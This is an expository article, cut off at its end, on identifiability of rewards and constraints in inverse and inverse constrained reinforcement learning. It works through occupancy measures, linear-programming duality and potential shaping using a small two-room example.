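# Identifiability of constraints in inverse reinforcement learning

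## Decision processes, constraints and what behaviour shows

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals, expressed as a reward function, from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) he and Andrew Ng characterised the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

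Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), a newer field related to inverse reinforcement learning, aims to infer the limits an agent respects while it pursues its reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway. The right gap to the next car depends on speed, traffic and weather and is hard to write down as a formula, but drivers keep such gaps every day and an observer can record them.

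Different rewards, or different constraints, can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then no amount of observation can distinguish them. A reward or constraint is identifiable to the extent that behaviour rules out the alternatives. That extent depends on the environment in which the agent acts.

### Decision processes with and without constraints

The standard model of such an environment is the finite Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states s and a finite set of actions a. Its dynamics P give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given these, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. A start distribution ν₀ gives the probability of beginning in each state, and a reward r assigns a number r(s, a) to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ =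 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

A policy π is a rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each action. Its return is the expected discounted total of reward,

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and an optimal policy has the highest return.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a constraint cost c(s, a) for each state-action pair and a threshold b. A typical cost is 1 in a dangerous state and 0 elsewhere. The agent still maximises its return, but only among policies whose expected discounted total cost is at most b. There can be several costs, each with its own threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and describes it as the prevailing formalism for safe reinforcement learning.

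A constraint of this sort limits the average cost across trajectories. Liu and colleagues call it hard if the threshold b equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, because then no trajectory may exceed that minimum. If b is higher, the constraint is soft, and some trajectories may cost far more than b as long as the average stays within it. Some real limits are stricter and must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware.

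### Two inverse problems

In one version of the inverse problem, the observer knows the constraints but not the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study this version in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The task is to take expert demonstrations and a CMDP without its reward r, and find a reward for which the expert is optimal.

In ICRL, the observer knows the reward and infers the constraint cost. Some authors call this task inverse constraint learning, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). The reward is assumed to be known more for convenience than realism. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint account for the same demonstrations, so researchers fix the reward to have a better chance of identifying the constraint.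 Any error in the assumed reward can then end up in the inferred constraint.

Copying the expert's policy would be enough if the copy were perfect and the task never changed. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state. Liu and colleagues object that a small prediction error takes the learner off the expert's path, after which errors accumulate, and that a cloned policy transfers badly to an environment with other dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also note that the clone stays tied to the dynamics it came from, while a reward can, in principle, be used under new ones, such as a different friction on a robot's workbench or a wetter road. Ng and Russell's early formulation, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, was that the reward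 is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". However, a reward that explains behaviour in one environment may still be the wrong reward for another.

A similar reason favours inferring the constraint itself over a reward that only discourages breaking it. Liu and colleagues imagine an expert who can take a short path worth 10 through some state, or a longer path worth 9 around it, and who always goes around. An observer can conclude either that the state is forbidden or that it carries a penalty of, for example, 1.5, which reduces the short path's value to 8.5. If the longer path is worth only 8 in a new environment, an agent with the inferred prohibition still goes around, while an agent with the inferred penalty goes through the state, because 8.5 is more than 8. Which agent is right depends on whether the expert was obeying a rule or weighing a penalty, and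 the original demonstrations are consistent with both.

### Behaviour as a vector of frequencies

To see which explanations fit a behaviour, it helps to describe the behaviour in a form in which rewards and costs act simply. The occupancy measure μ of a policy does this. It records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

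The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1. If the process stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ, μ(s, a) would be the probability that the agent's last step was taking action a in state s.

The return follows in two steps. The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all pairs, of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) times r(s, a). Multiply this by (1 − γ)γᵗ, add over all times, and exchange the order of the sums. The result is

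(1 − γ) J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) = ⟨μ, r⟩.

The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives the identity in this form. Kushwaha and colleagues define the occupancy measure with the factor (1 − γ) but omit it when they write the return. This slip does not affect the ranking of policies, but it does affect thresholds. At γ = 0.9, a limit of 0.45 with the factor is equivalent to a limit of 4.5 without it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply the factor to both rewards and costs. All the numbers below use their scale, on which the CMDP is to maximise ⟨μ, r⟩ subject to ⟨μ, c⟩ ≤ b.

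Not every list of frequencies belongs to a policy. An agent cannot spend half its time in a state that it never enters. The flow constraints express this requirement:

(E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ν₀, μ ≥ 0.

Here E and P are tables with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state. The row of P for the pair (s, a) holds the probabilities of the next state. The row of E has a 1 in the column of s and zeros elsewhere. The raised T means that the table acts on its side, so that the system contains one equation per state. For state s it is

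Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). In words: the time spent in s equals the share that comes from starting there, plus γ times the flow that arrives from every state, s included. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets the equations as keeping probability mass consistent with the transitions.

Conversely, any μ that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. In that policy, π(a | s) is μ(s, a) divided by the total time in s. In states that the agent never visits, this ratio is zero over zero, so any action probabilities are possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign equal probabilities in such states as a convention.

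### A process with two rooms

A very small process is enough to make all this concrete. It has two rooms, 0 and 1, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Both always succeed: "stay" leaves the agent where it is and "move" takes it to the other room. The agent starts in room 0, and γ = 0.9. There are four state-action pairs, always in the order (0, stay), (0, move), (1, stay), (1, move), so a reward, a cost or an occupancy measure is a list of four numbers. The flow constraints are two equations, one for each room:

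0.1 μ(0, stay) + μ(0, move) − 0.9 μ(1, move) = 0.1

−0.9 μ(0, move) + 0.1 μ(1, stay) + μ(1, move) = 0

Rearranging the equation for room 1 shows that the time in room 1 equals nine tenths of the moves out of room 0 plus nine tenths of the stays in room 1. The start adds nothing because the agent never starts in room 1.

Policies that never randomise produce just three occupancy measures:

| Policy | (0, stay) | (0, move) | (1, stay) | (1, move) |
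|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to room 1, then stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Move at every step | 0 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.474 |

There are four such policies, but two of them stay in room 0 and differ only in what they would do in room 1, which they never reach.

Four unknowns and two equations leave two dimensions, and the occupancy measures of all policies fill a triangle whose corners are the three rows of the table. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the occupancy measures of any finite process as a convex polytope whose corners correspond to the deterministic policies. Since the return is linear in μ, some corner always attains the maximum. A constraint adds one linear inequality, which removes part of the polytope and can create new corners that don't correspond to any deterministic policy.

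Suppose the reward is 1 for staying in room 1 and 0 otherwise, every step in room 1 has a cost of 1 whatever the agent does there, and b = 0.45. Of the three corners, only "stay in room 0" keeps within the threshold, and its reward is 0. The best policy within the threshold has the occupancy measure (0.5, 0.05, 0.45, 0), halfway between the first two rows of the table. It moves out of room 0 with probability 1/11 at each step, then stays in room 1, for a reward of 0.45. Altman proved that finite CMDPs have optimal stationary policies, which may need to randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues connect the randomness with multiple constraints, but this example requires it with only one.

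In the same example, an observer who ignores the constraint would look for a reward that makes the expert's halfway policy optimal among all policies. Because this policy lies in the middle of an edge and the return is linear, any such reward must make both ends of the edge optimal too. One end is "move to room 1, then stay", whose cost of 0.9 is twice the threshold. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves more generally that in some CMDPs, every reward that IRL could return has optimal policies that break the constraint. The argument applies to an agent that maximises reward alone, with no bonus for randomness.

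### The linear algebra of costs

A list of four numbers is a vector, which can represent a point in four-dimensional space or an arrow from the origin to that point. Three dimensions are enough for the pictures.

A subspace is a flat set through the origin that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. In ordinary space, any line or plane through the origin is a subspace. The columns of a table of numbers generate a subspace, written im (for image), which consists of all the vectors you can get by scaling the columns and adding them. Adding a subspace to a point gives a parallel copy of the subspace through that point.

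Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to the vector, like the shadow of a stick on the floor when the sun is directly overhead. Subtracting the projection from the vector leaves a remainder that is orthogonal to the subspace. For example, the cost of time in room 1 is the vector (0, 0, 1, 1). Its projection onto the line through (1, 1, 1, 1) replaces each entry with the average, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The remainder is (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and its inner product with (1, 1, 1, 1) is zero.

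A cone also allows sums and multiples, but not negative multiples. One arrow generates a ray, and two arrows generate the wedge between them. Cones suit inequalities because a limit on cost pushes the agent's behaviour in only one direction.

In these terms, a cost on the two-room process is a point in four-dimensional space, and each policy's total cost is the inner product of that point with the policy's point in the triangle. Some costs are indistinguishable. For example, changing the cost from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (5, 5, 6, 6) raises every policy's total by exactly 5, because the entries of μ add up to 1. If the threshold also rises by 5, the same policies remain allowed, so more data would not help to tell the two costs apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall Russell's observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour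 does not determine the reward.

A single demonstration rules out very little, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so fits whatever the expert does. It is fairer to imagine an observer who knows how every policy on the triangle ranks against every other, and to ask which costs on the four state-action pairs even that observer could not tell apart.

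## How linear programming shows which costs cannot be told apart, 1960 to 2008

Around 1960, before inverse reinforcement learning existed, researchers in operations research showed that an optimal policy can be found by solving a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Every linear programme is paired with another, called its dual. In a decision process, the dual variables assign a number to each state. The same kind of numbers generate the costs that cannot be detected by comparing policies.

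### The decision problem as a linear programme

Manne (1960), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, started from inventory control, where the state is the stock in hand and the decision is how much to order. In a discussion-paper version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, the unknowns are the joint probabilities of being in state i and making decision j, which are occupancy measures for a process that runs forever without discounting. D'Epenoux published the discounted version the same year. Manne left open whether the method would save computing time, but he found it interesting that it linked linear programming to dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of its successors and had until then been a separate subject.

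In the notation used so far, the discounted programme is

maximise ⟨μ, r⟩ subject to (E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ν₀, μ ≥ 0.

These are the same flow constraints, and a limit ⟨μ, c⟩ ≤ b adds only one row. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros point out in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) that traditional dynamic programming cannot handle such safety constraints and secondary costs.

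The linear form also explains when an agent has to randomise. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note in the same journal issue as Manne's article, proves from the properties of linear programmes that Manne's problem always has an optimal solution without randomness. For the discounted programme, you can see this by counting. The flow constraints give one equation per state, and a corner of the polytope has at most as many positive entries as there are equations. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, so if the agent visits every state, a corner has exactly one positive entry per state, which means one action in each. A threshold adds one equation, so a corner can have one more positive entry. This is why the halfway policy in the two-room process, (0.5, 0.05, 0.45, 0), has three.

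To derive the dual, attach a number v(s) to every state and suppose that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every pair (s, a),

or, in tables, (E − γP)v ≥ r. Then every occupancy measure μ satisfies

⟨μ, r⟩ ≤ ⟨μ, (E − γP)v⟩ = ⟨(E − γP)ᵀμ, v⟩ = (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, v⟩.

The inequality holds because μ has no negative entries. The next step moves the table to the other side of the inner product, and the last one uses the flow constraints. So any such v gives a ceiling on the return of all policies at once. The dual programme searches for the lowest ceiling:

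minimise (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, v⟩ subject to (E − γP)v ≥ r.

The optimal value function V* satisfies the inequalities, with equality for the best action in each state. V*(s) is the highest expected discounted total that the agent can collect from s onwards, so (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, V*⟩ is the return of the optimal policy. The upper bound given by V* therefore equals the highest return, and the two programmes have the same optimum.

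In the two-room process, let the reward again be 1 for staying in room 1 and 0 otherwise. Room 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and room 0 is worth 9, because the agent needs one step to reach room 1. The agent starts in room 0, so the ceiling is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which is the return of "move to room 1, then stay". The gaps in the four dual inequalities are 0.9 for (0, stay), 0 for (0, move), 0 for (1, stay) and 1.9 for (1, move). The optimal policy uses only the pairs with a gap of zero.

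Authors name the two programmes differently. People who solve decision processes usually begin with the programme over values, so Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, call the programme over occupancy measures the "Dual LP".

### Costs that shift every policy by the same amount

The chain of equations above works for any function on states, whether or not it satisfies the dual inequalities. Take an arbitrary function η and define

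u = (E − γP)η, that is, u(s, a) = η(s) − γ E[η(s′)].

Adding u to a reward changes the return of a policy to

⟨μ, r + u⟩ = ⟨μ, r⟩ + (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, η⟩.

The extra term does not contain μ, so it shifts every policy's return by the same constant. This makes u orthogonal to the difference between any two occupancy measures μ and μ′, so ⟨μ − μ′, u⟩ = 0. The set of all such u is the shaping subspace U. Because U is a subspace, it contains −u whenever it contains u, so the argument applies equally to costs.

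The same fact holds along a single trajectory. The agent collects η(s₀) − γη(s₁) at the first step, γη(s₁) − γ²η(s₂) at the second, and so on. When these are added up, every term cancels except η(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

For the two rooms, write η = (η₀, η₁). The members of U are

(0.1η₀, η₀ − 0.9η₁, 0.1η₁, η₁ − 0.9η₀).

If η = (50, 50), this is (5, 5, 5, 5), the constant that turned (0, 0, 1, 1) into the indistinguishable cost (5, 5, 6, 6). A less obvious case is η = (0, −10), for which u = (0, 9, −1, −10). Add it to the cost of 1 for every step in room 1:

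(0, 0, 1, 1) + (0, 9, −1, −10) = (0, 9, 0, −9).

The new cost is a refundable entry fee. The agent pays 9 when it moves into room 1, nothing while it is there, and gets 9 back when it moves out. At γ = 0.9, the fee equals the cost of staying forever at 1 per step, discounted to the moment of entry (0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9). An agent that enters at step 0 and leaves at step 1 pays 9 and gets back 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the visit costs 0.9, the same as one discounted step in the room. Both costs total 0.9 for "move to room 1, then stay" and 0.474 for "move at every step". Here the constant (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, η⟩ is zero, because η is zero in the starting room, so the threshold needs no adjustment. No behaviour in this process could show whether the agent is charged for each step in the room or pays a refundable fee on entry.

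The equivalence depends on how reliably the doors work. If "move" from room 0 failed half the time, the agent would also incur the fee of 9 on failed attempts, and the two costs would no longer be equivalent.

U always has dimension n, the number of states, because only η = 0 gives u = 0. If u is zero, then η(s) equals γ E[η(s′)] for every state-action pair. The largest absolute value of η is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ < 1, it must be zero. With n states and m actions, a cost consists of nm numbers. Comparisons between policies can determine only n(m − 1) of these nm degrees of freedom. The gridworld in which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theory has 36 cells and 4 actions, so comparisons can determine 108 of the 144 degrees of freedom and leave 36 undetermined. With only one action per state, they could determine none, because the agent would have no choices.

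If we choose one reference action in each state, exactly one η makes the cost of every reference action zero. The n(m − 1) surviving numbers are then the costs of the other actions relative to the reference. With "stay" as the reference, this procedure gives the entry fee, (0, 9, 0, −9), which is the only cost equivalent to (0, 0, 1, 1) in which staying has zero cost in both rooms.

If the agent can reach every state, U also contains every undetectable change in cost. A policy that picks all actions with equal probability then has an occupancy measure with no zero entries, so a small step in any direction that respects the flow equations leads to another valid occupancy measure. Those directions are all the vectors orthogonal to U. A change that shifts every policy's expected cost by the same amount must be orthogonal to all these directions, so it lies in U. U is therefore exactly the set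 of undetectable changes.

Unreachable states make more of the cost ambiguous. Suppose there is a third, locked room with the same two actions, where "move" leads out to room 0 but nothing leads in. A cost now has six numbers and U has three dimensions. The occupancy measures still fill only a triangle, so the observer learns two dimensions of the cost and the other four remain ambiguous. Three of these are the dimensions of U. The fourth is the difference in cost between the two actions inside the locked room, which behaviour elsewhere does not reveal. In general, k unreachable states add k(m − 1) dimensions to the ambiguity.

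Doubling a cost and its threshold together changes no ranking or limit, even though the difference between the doubled cost and the original is not usually in U. An observer who knows only rankings can therefore determine a cost at best up to adding a member of U and multiplying by a positive factor. An observer who also knows the size of the differences in return, or the strength of some other motive that the agent trades against its reward, can determine the factor.

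### Potential shaping

Computer scientists also arrived at the subspace U through reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. This is risky because the agent may learn to collect the added rewards instead of doing the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to added rewards of the wrong form.

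The two-room example can reproduce such a failure. The task is still to stay in room 1, which gives a reward of 1 per step. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each entry into the room. "Move to room 1, then stay" now has a return of 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. "Move at every step" collects the bonus repeatedly and has a return of 0.526 × 3 = 1.58, so the optimal agent keeps walking in and out. Any bonus above about 2.1 has this effect.

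The safe form adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from s to s′, where Φ is a function on states called the potential. Averaged over the possible next states, this is η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] with η = −Φ, a member of U. To make the entry bonus of 3 safe, the designer would have to subtract 3.33 for leaving and 0.33 for every step of staying. The resulting shaping vector, (0, 3, −0.33, −3.33), adds nothing to the return of any policy that starts in room 0. Ng and colleagues also explained how to build the potential from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

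According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potential shaping and positive linear transformations are also the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the process. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state this last condition as the freedom to choose the dynamics P arbitrarily. If P is fixed and known, many other changes preserve the optimal policy. In the two-room process, adding a reward of 0.5 for staying in room 0 preserves it because the gap in the dual inequality for that state-action pair is 0.9. But if the door to room 1 sticks and "move" succeeds with a probability below one ninth, the same addition changes the optimal policy from repeatedly trying the door to staying in room 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterising all the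 transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that follows each action in each state, and these need initial values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two also behave identically, so even an observer who watches the whole learning process may be unable to tell whether an agent received shaping rewards or started with higher Q-values.

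### Which rewards make a given behaviour optimal

U is what an observer who can rank all policies still cannot determine. In practice, an observer sees one expert and knows at most that this expert's policy is optimal. Finding the rewards that fit means starting from a solution to the linear programme and working out which objectives make it optimal. For this reason, Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies inverse reinforcement learning as inverse optimisation.

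The tool for the inversion is complementary slackness, the rule that an optimal solution puts weight only where the dual inequalities have no gap. Call the gaps w:

w = (E − γP)v − r, with w ≥ 0.

Taking the inner product with the expert's occupancy measure μᴱ gives

⟨μᴱ, w⟩ = (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, v⟩ − ⟨μᴱ, r⟩,

which is the distance between the ceiling and the expert's return. If the expert is optimal, choose v = V* and the distance is zero. Since neither μᴱ nor w has negative entries, w must then be zero wherever μᴱ is positive. Conversely, if some v gives gaps w ≥ 0 that are zero on every pair the expert uses, the expert's return equals the ceiling and no policy can do better.

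Now solve for the reward: r = (E − γP)v − w. The first term can be any member of U, and the second subtracts any non-negative amount from pairs that the expert never uses. The feasible set, which contains all rewards under which the expert is optimal, is therefore

U + cone{ −e(s, a) : μᴱ(s, a) = 0 },

where e(s, a) is the vector with a 1 for the pair (s, a) and zeros elsewhere. In words: start from a reward in U, which makes all policies equally good, and lower the reward of unused actions as much as you like. For costs, raise the cost of unused actions instead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain this set as a special case of a theorem with further terms for regularisation and for constraints.

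Take an expert who moves to room 1 and stays there. The unused pairs are (0, stay) and (1, move), so the rewards that fit are

(0.1η₀ − w₁, η₀ − 0.9η₁, 0.1η₁, η₁ − 0.9η₀ − w₂), with w₁, w₂ ≥ 0.

The reward used above, 1 for staying in room 1, belongs to this set. It corresponds to the optimal values η = (9, 10) and the two gaps from the dual programme, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 1.9.

Projecting the four-dimensional space of rewards off U leaves a plane. Each reward that doesn't give all policies the same return has a direction in this plane, which determines the optimal corner of the triangle of occupancy measures. Two corners tie in each of three boundary directions. "Stay in room 0" is optimal for about 130 of the 360 degrees, "move to room 1, then stay" for 121 and "move at every step" for 109. In this process, watching a deterministic expert for an unlimited time therefore excludes roughly two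 thirds of the directions, but doesn't show which of the remaining ones is right.

The cone is smaller when the expert randomises. The expert halfway between the first two corners leaves only (1, move) unused. Apart from U and scale, one direction remains, in which those two corners have equal value, higher than the third's. An expert who uses every action in every state leaves no cone, so the feasible set is U. The reward is then identified up to U, but every reward in U makes all policies equally good. An expert who maximises only reward must therefore be indifferent between all policies. This does not follow if the expert has a separate motive for randomness, such as an entropy bonus.

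States that an expert could have reached but avoids lie between these cases. Suppose the expert stays in room 0, where both actions have zero reward. Then staying in room 1 can have any negative reward, but not a positive one, because the expert would have gone there. If moving into room 1 instead has a reward of −9, then staying there can have a reward of up to 1 per step and still be compatible with the expert's choice. The observer learns that going to room 1 is not worthwhile, but cannot tell how much of this is due to the reward for moving and how much to the reward for staying there.

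### Ng and Russell's condition

The best-known description of the feasible set is older than this derivation and looks different. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the reward R depends only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the expert always takes action a₁, and let P₁ and Pₐ be the tables of next-state probabilities under a₁ and under another action a. The expert is optimal in every state exactly when

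(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where I is the identity table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The inequality P₁v ≥ Pₐv follows from the gaps. On the expert's own pairs the gap is zero, so v = R + γP₁v, which gives v = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. On all other pairs the gap is non-negative, so v ≥ R + γPₐv. Substituting R + γP₁v for v on the left, cancelling R and dividing by γ gives P₁v ≥ Pₐv. In each state, the average value of the next state is therefore at least as high under the expert's action as under any alternative. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the same inequality from Bellman's principle that an optimal policy picks the action with the highest value in each state.

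Ng and Russell require the expert to be optimal from every state, while the linear programme requires optimality only from the start distribution. The two requirements are the same if the process can start in any state.

For the expert who moves to room 1 and stays, the condition reduces to the intuitive requirement that room 1's reward be at least as high as room 0's. With R = (R₀, R₁), room 1 has value 10R₁ and room 0 has value R₀ + 9R₁. The expert's action always leads to room 1 and the other action always leads to room 0, so the condition is 10R₁ ≥ R₀ + 9R₁, which simplifies to R₁ ≥ R₀.

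"At least" allows R₁ = R₀, and so allows the reward that is zero everywhere. This reward is always feasible, because with r = 0, choosing v = 0 gives w = 0, and the conditions hold whatever the expert does. It is the tip of every feasible cone, so a method that looks only for a reward under which the expert is optimal may return it. Researchers have dealt with this by adding a criterion for choosing within the set, so the choice reflects the criterion and not the data. One family of methods selects rewards under which the expert beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and another puts a probability distribution over rewards.

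### Unknown weights as dual variables

Syed and colleagues avoided the choice by not recovering a reward at all. Their problem is apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004. The true reward is an unknown weighted average of known basis rewards r₁, …, r_k. A driver's reward may depend on speed, on the position of other cars and on the terrain, for example, in unknown proportions. The apprentice needs a policy that does at least as well as the expert's whatever the proportions are. As a linear programme:

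maximise B subject to B ≤ ⟨μ − μᴱ, rᵢ⟩ for each i, and the flow constraints on μ.

B is the apprentice's advantage over the expert under the least favourable basis reward, and therefore under the least favourable weights. It can't be negative at the optimum, because copying the expert gives B = 0. Earlier algorithms solved a series of decision problems and returned a random mixture of the resulting policies. Syed and colleagues solve one linear programme and return a single policy, and their method was up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. They also showed how to turn any such mixture into one policy with the same return, by averaging the policies' occupancy measures and computing the action probabilities from the average, which still satisfies the flow constraints.

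How far the apprentice may depart from the expert depends on the basis rewards. If there is only one, the reward is known and the apprentice does not need the expert. At the other extreme, there is a basis reward for every state-action pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. To do at least as well as the expert on all of them, the apprentice must visit every pair at least as often as the expert does. Since each one's visit frequencies add up to 1, the apprentice's must match the expert's exactly.

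In between, the apprentice may do better than the expert, which Syed and colleagues regard as protection against bad demonstrations. When the expert is obeying a constraint, however, this can lead the apprentice to break it. For example, the halfway expert in the two-room process spends 0.45 of the time in room 1 because a threshold allows no more. Suppose the basis rewards are (0, 0, 1, 0) for staying in room 1 and (0, 0, 1, 1) for being there. The expert scores 0.45 on both. The programme returns "move to room 1, then stay", which scores 0.9 on both, with B = 0.45. It treats the expert's compliance as poor performance, and the apprentice exceeds the threshold.

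The weights disappear from this programme, but they come back in its dual. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros worked this out in 2021. Each of the k inequalities has a dual variable wᵢ ≥ 0, and these variables must add up to 1. Together they define a reward r_w = w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k. In terms of rewards (the original uses costs), the dual is

minimise (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, v⟩ − ⟨μᴱ, r_w⟩ subject to (E − γP)v ≥ r_w.

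For fixed weights, minimizing over v reduces the first term to the highest possible return under r_w. The objective is then the expert's shortfall, the difference between that return and the expert's own. Solving the dual therefore means finding the weights that minimize this shortfall. If the expert is optimal for the true weights, the minimum is zero, and the solutions are exactly the weights for which the expert is optimal, each paired with its optimal value function. The set of dual solutions is the feasible set of inverse reinforcement learning, restricted to weighted averages of the basis rewards.

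Even with only two candidate costs, this set can be large. Suppose one is time in room 0, (1, 1, 0, 0), with weight w, and the other is the effort of moving, (0, 1, 0, 1), with weight 1 − w. The total cost is then w for staying in room 0, 1 − 0.474w for moving at every step, and 0.1 for moving once and then staying. An expert who moves once and then stays is optimal for every w from 0.1 to 1, so the demonstrations show only that time in room 0 has at least a tenth of the weight.

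If the expert isn't optimal for any weights, the dual returns weights under which the apprentice's policy is optimal. The recovered reward then no longer explains the demonstrations, as with the halfway expert above. But the derivation requires very few assumptions about the expert's policy, which may depend on the entire history. Kamoutsi and colleagues contrast this with Ng and Russell's condition, which comes from dynamic programming, and place their argument in a line of work on inverse linear programming that includes Ahuja and Orlin (2001).

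### Approximate feasible sets in continuous spaces

All of this assumes finite lists of states and actions. A robot's joint angles form a continuum, with one inequality for every point. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, carry complementary slackness over to this case, provided that the spaces are compact and that the costs and the dynamics don't change too abruptly. They work with costs, so the gap is the cost minus its shaping part, and they relax both conditions by a tolerance ε. A cost c belongs to the ε-feasible set if some function v on states satisfies

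⟨μᴱ, c − (E − γP)v⟩ ≤ ε and c − (E − γP)v ≥ −ε everywhere.

In this continuous version, (E − γP)v means v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], where the expectation is an integral over next states instead of a sum. μᴱ does not include the factor (1 − γ).

A cost is ε-feasible if and only if the expert's expected discounted total cost is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the optimum. This bound is the sum of ε from the first condition and ε/(1 − γ) from the second, because an error of ε at every step adds up to ε/(1 − γ) after discounting. The bound is 11ε at γ = 0.9 and 101ε at γ = 0.99, so patient agents require a much smaller ε. As ε goes to zero, the ε-feasible sets shrink to the true feasible set.

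To compute a cost, the 2024 paper builds the cost and the value function from a finite number of basis functions and looks for the combination with the smallest ε. Infinitely many inequalities remain, so the method enforces them only at randomly drawn state-action pairs and bounds the probability of a serious violation elsewhere. When the observer knows the expert's policy and the dynamics, the smallest achievable ε depends on how closely the basis functions can approximate the true cost and its value function. An observer who has only a finite set of demonstrations and a simulator also faces estimation error.

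The zero cost would pass all these tests, so Kamoutsi and colleagues add a normalisation that requires the gaps c − (E − γP)v to integrate to 1 over all state-action pairs. A constant cost fails because its gaps are zero everywhere. This argument holds only if every state is reachable. In the process with the locked room, setting v below its true value in that room creates gaps where no policy visits, and these can be made to sum to 1 while the cost is still zero.

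The normalisation cannot distinguish costs that differ by a member of U, because adding (E − γP)η to the cost and η to the value function leaves the gaps and their integral unchanged. For example, a charge for being in a place and the matching deposit paid on entry either both satisfy the normalisation or both fail it. Duality describes the whole set of explanations, including in continuous spaces, and a normalisation can remove the trivial ones. Choosing among costs that differ by a member of U requires information from outside the demonstrations.

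## When the subspace is the whole ambiguity, 2002 to 2022

If an expert always takes a best action, the feasible set is large. It consists of the shaping subspace U plus a cone for the actions the expert never uses, and it always includes the zero reward. If the agent is instead slightly random and favours better actions according to a known rule, the feasible set is a single shifted copy of U, with no cone. The zero reward then fits only an agent that picks every action equally often. Econometricians proved a version of this in 2002. In 2021 and 2022, machine learning researchers worked out when it holds and when an observer can narrow down the reward further.

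### An agent that values randomness

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. In state s it is

H(π(· | s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and log m if it takes m actions equally often. Entropy regularisation adds τ times this quantity to the reward at every step, so the agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + τ H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ].

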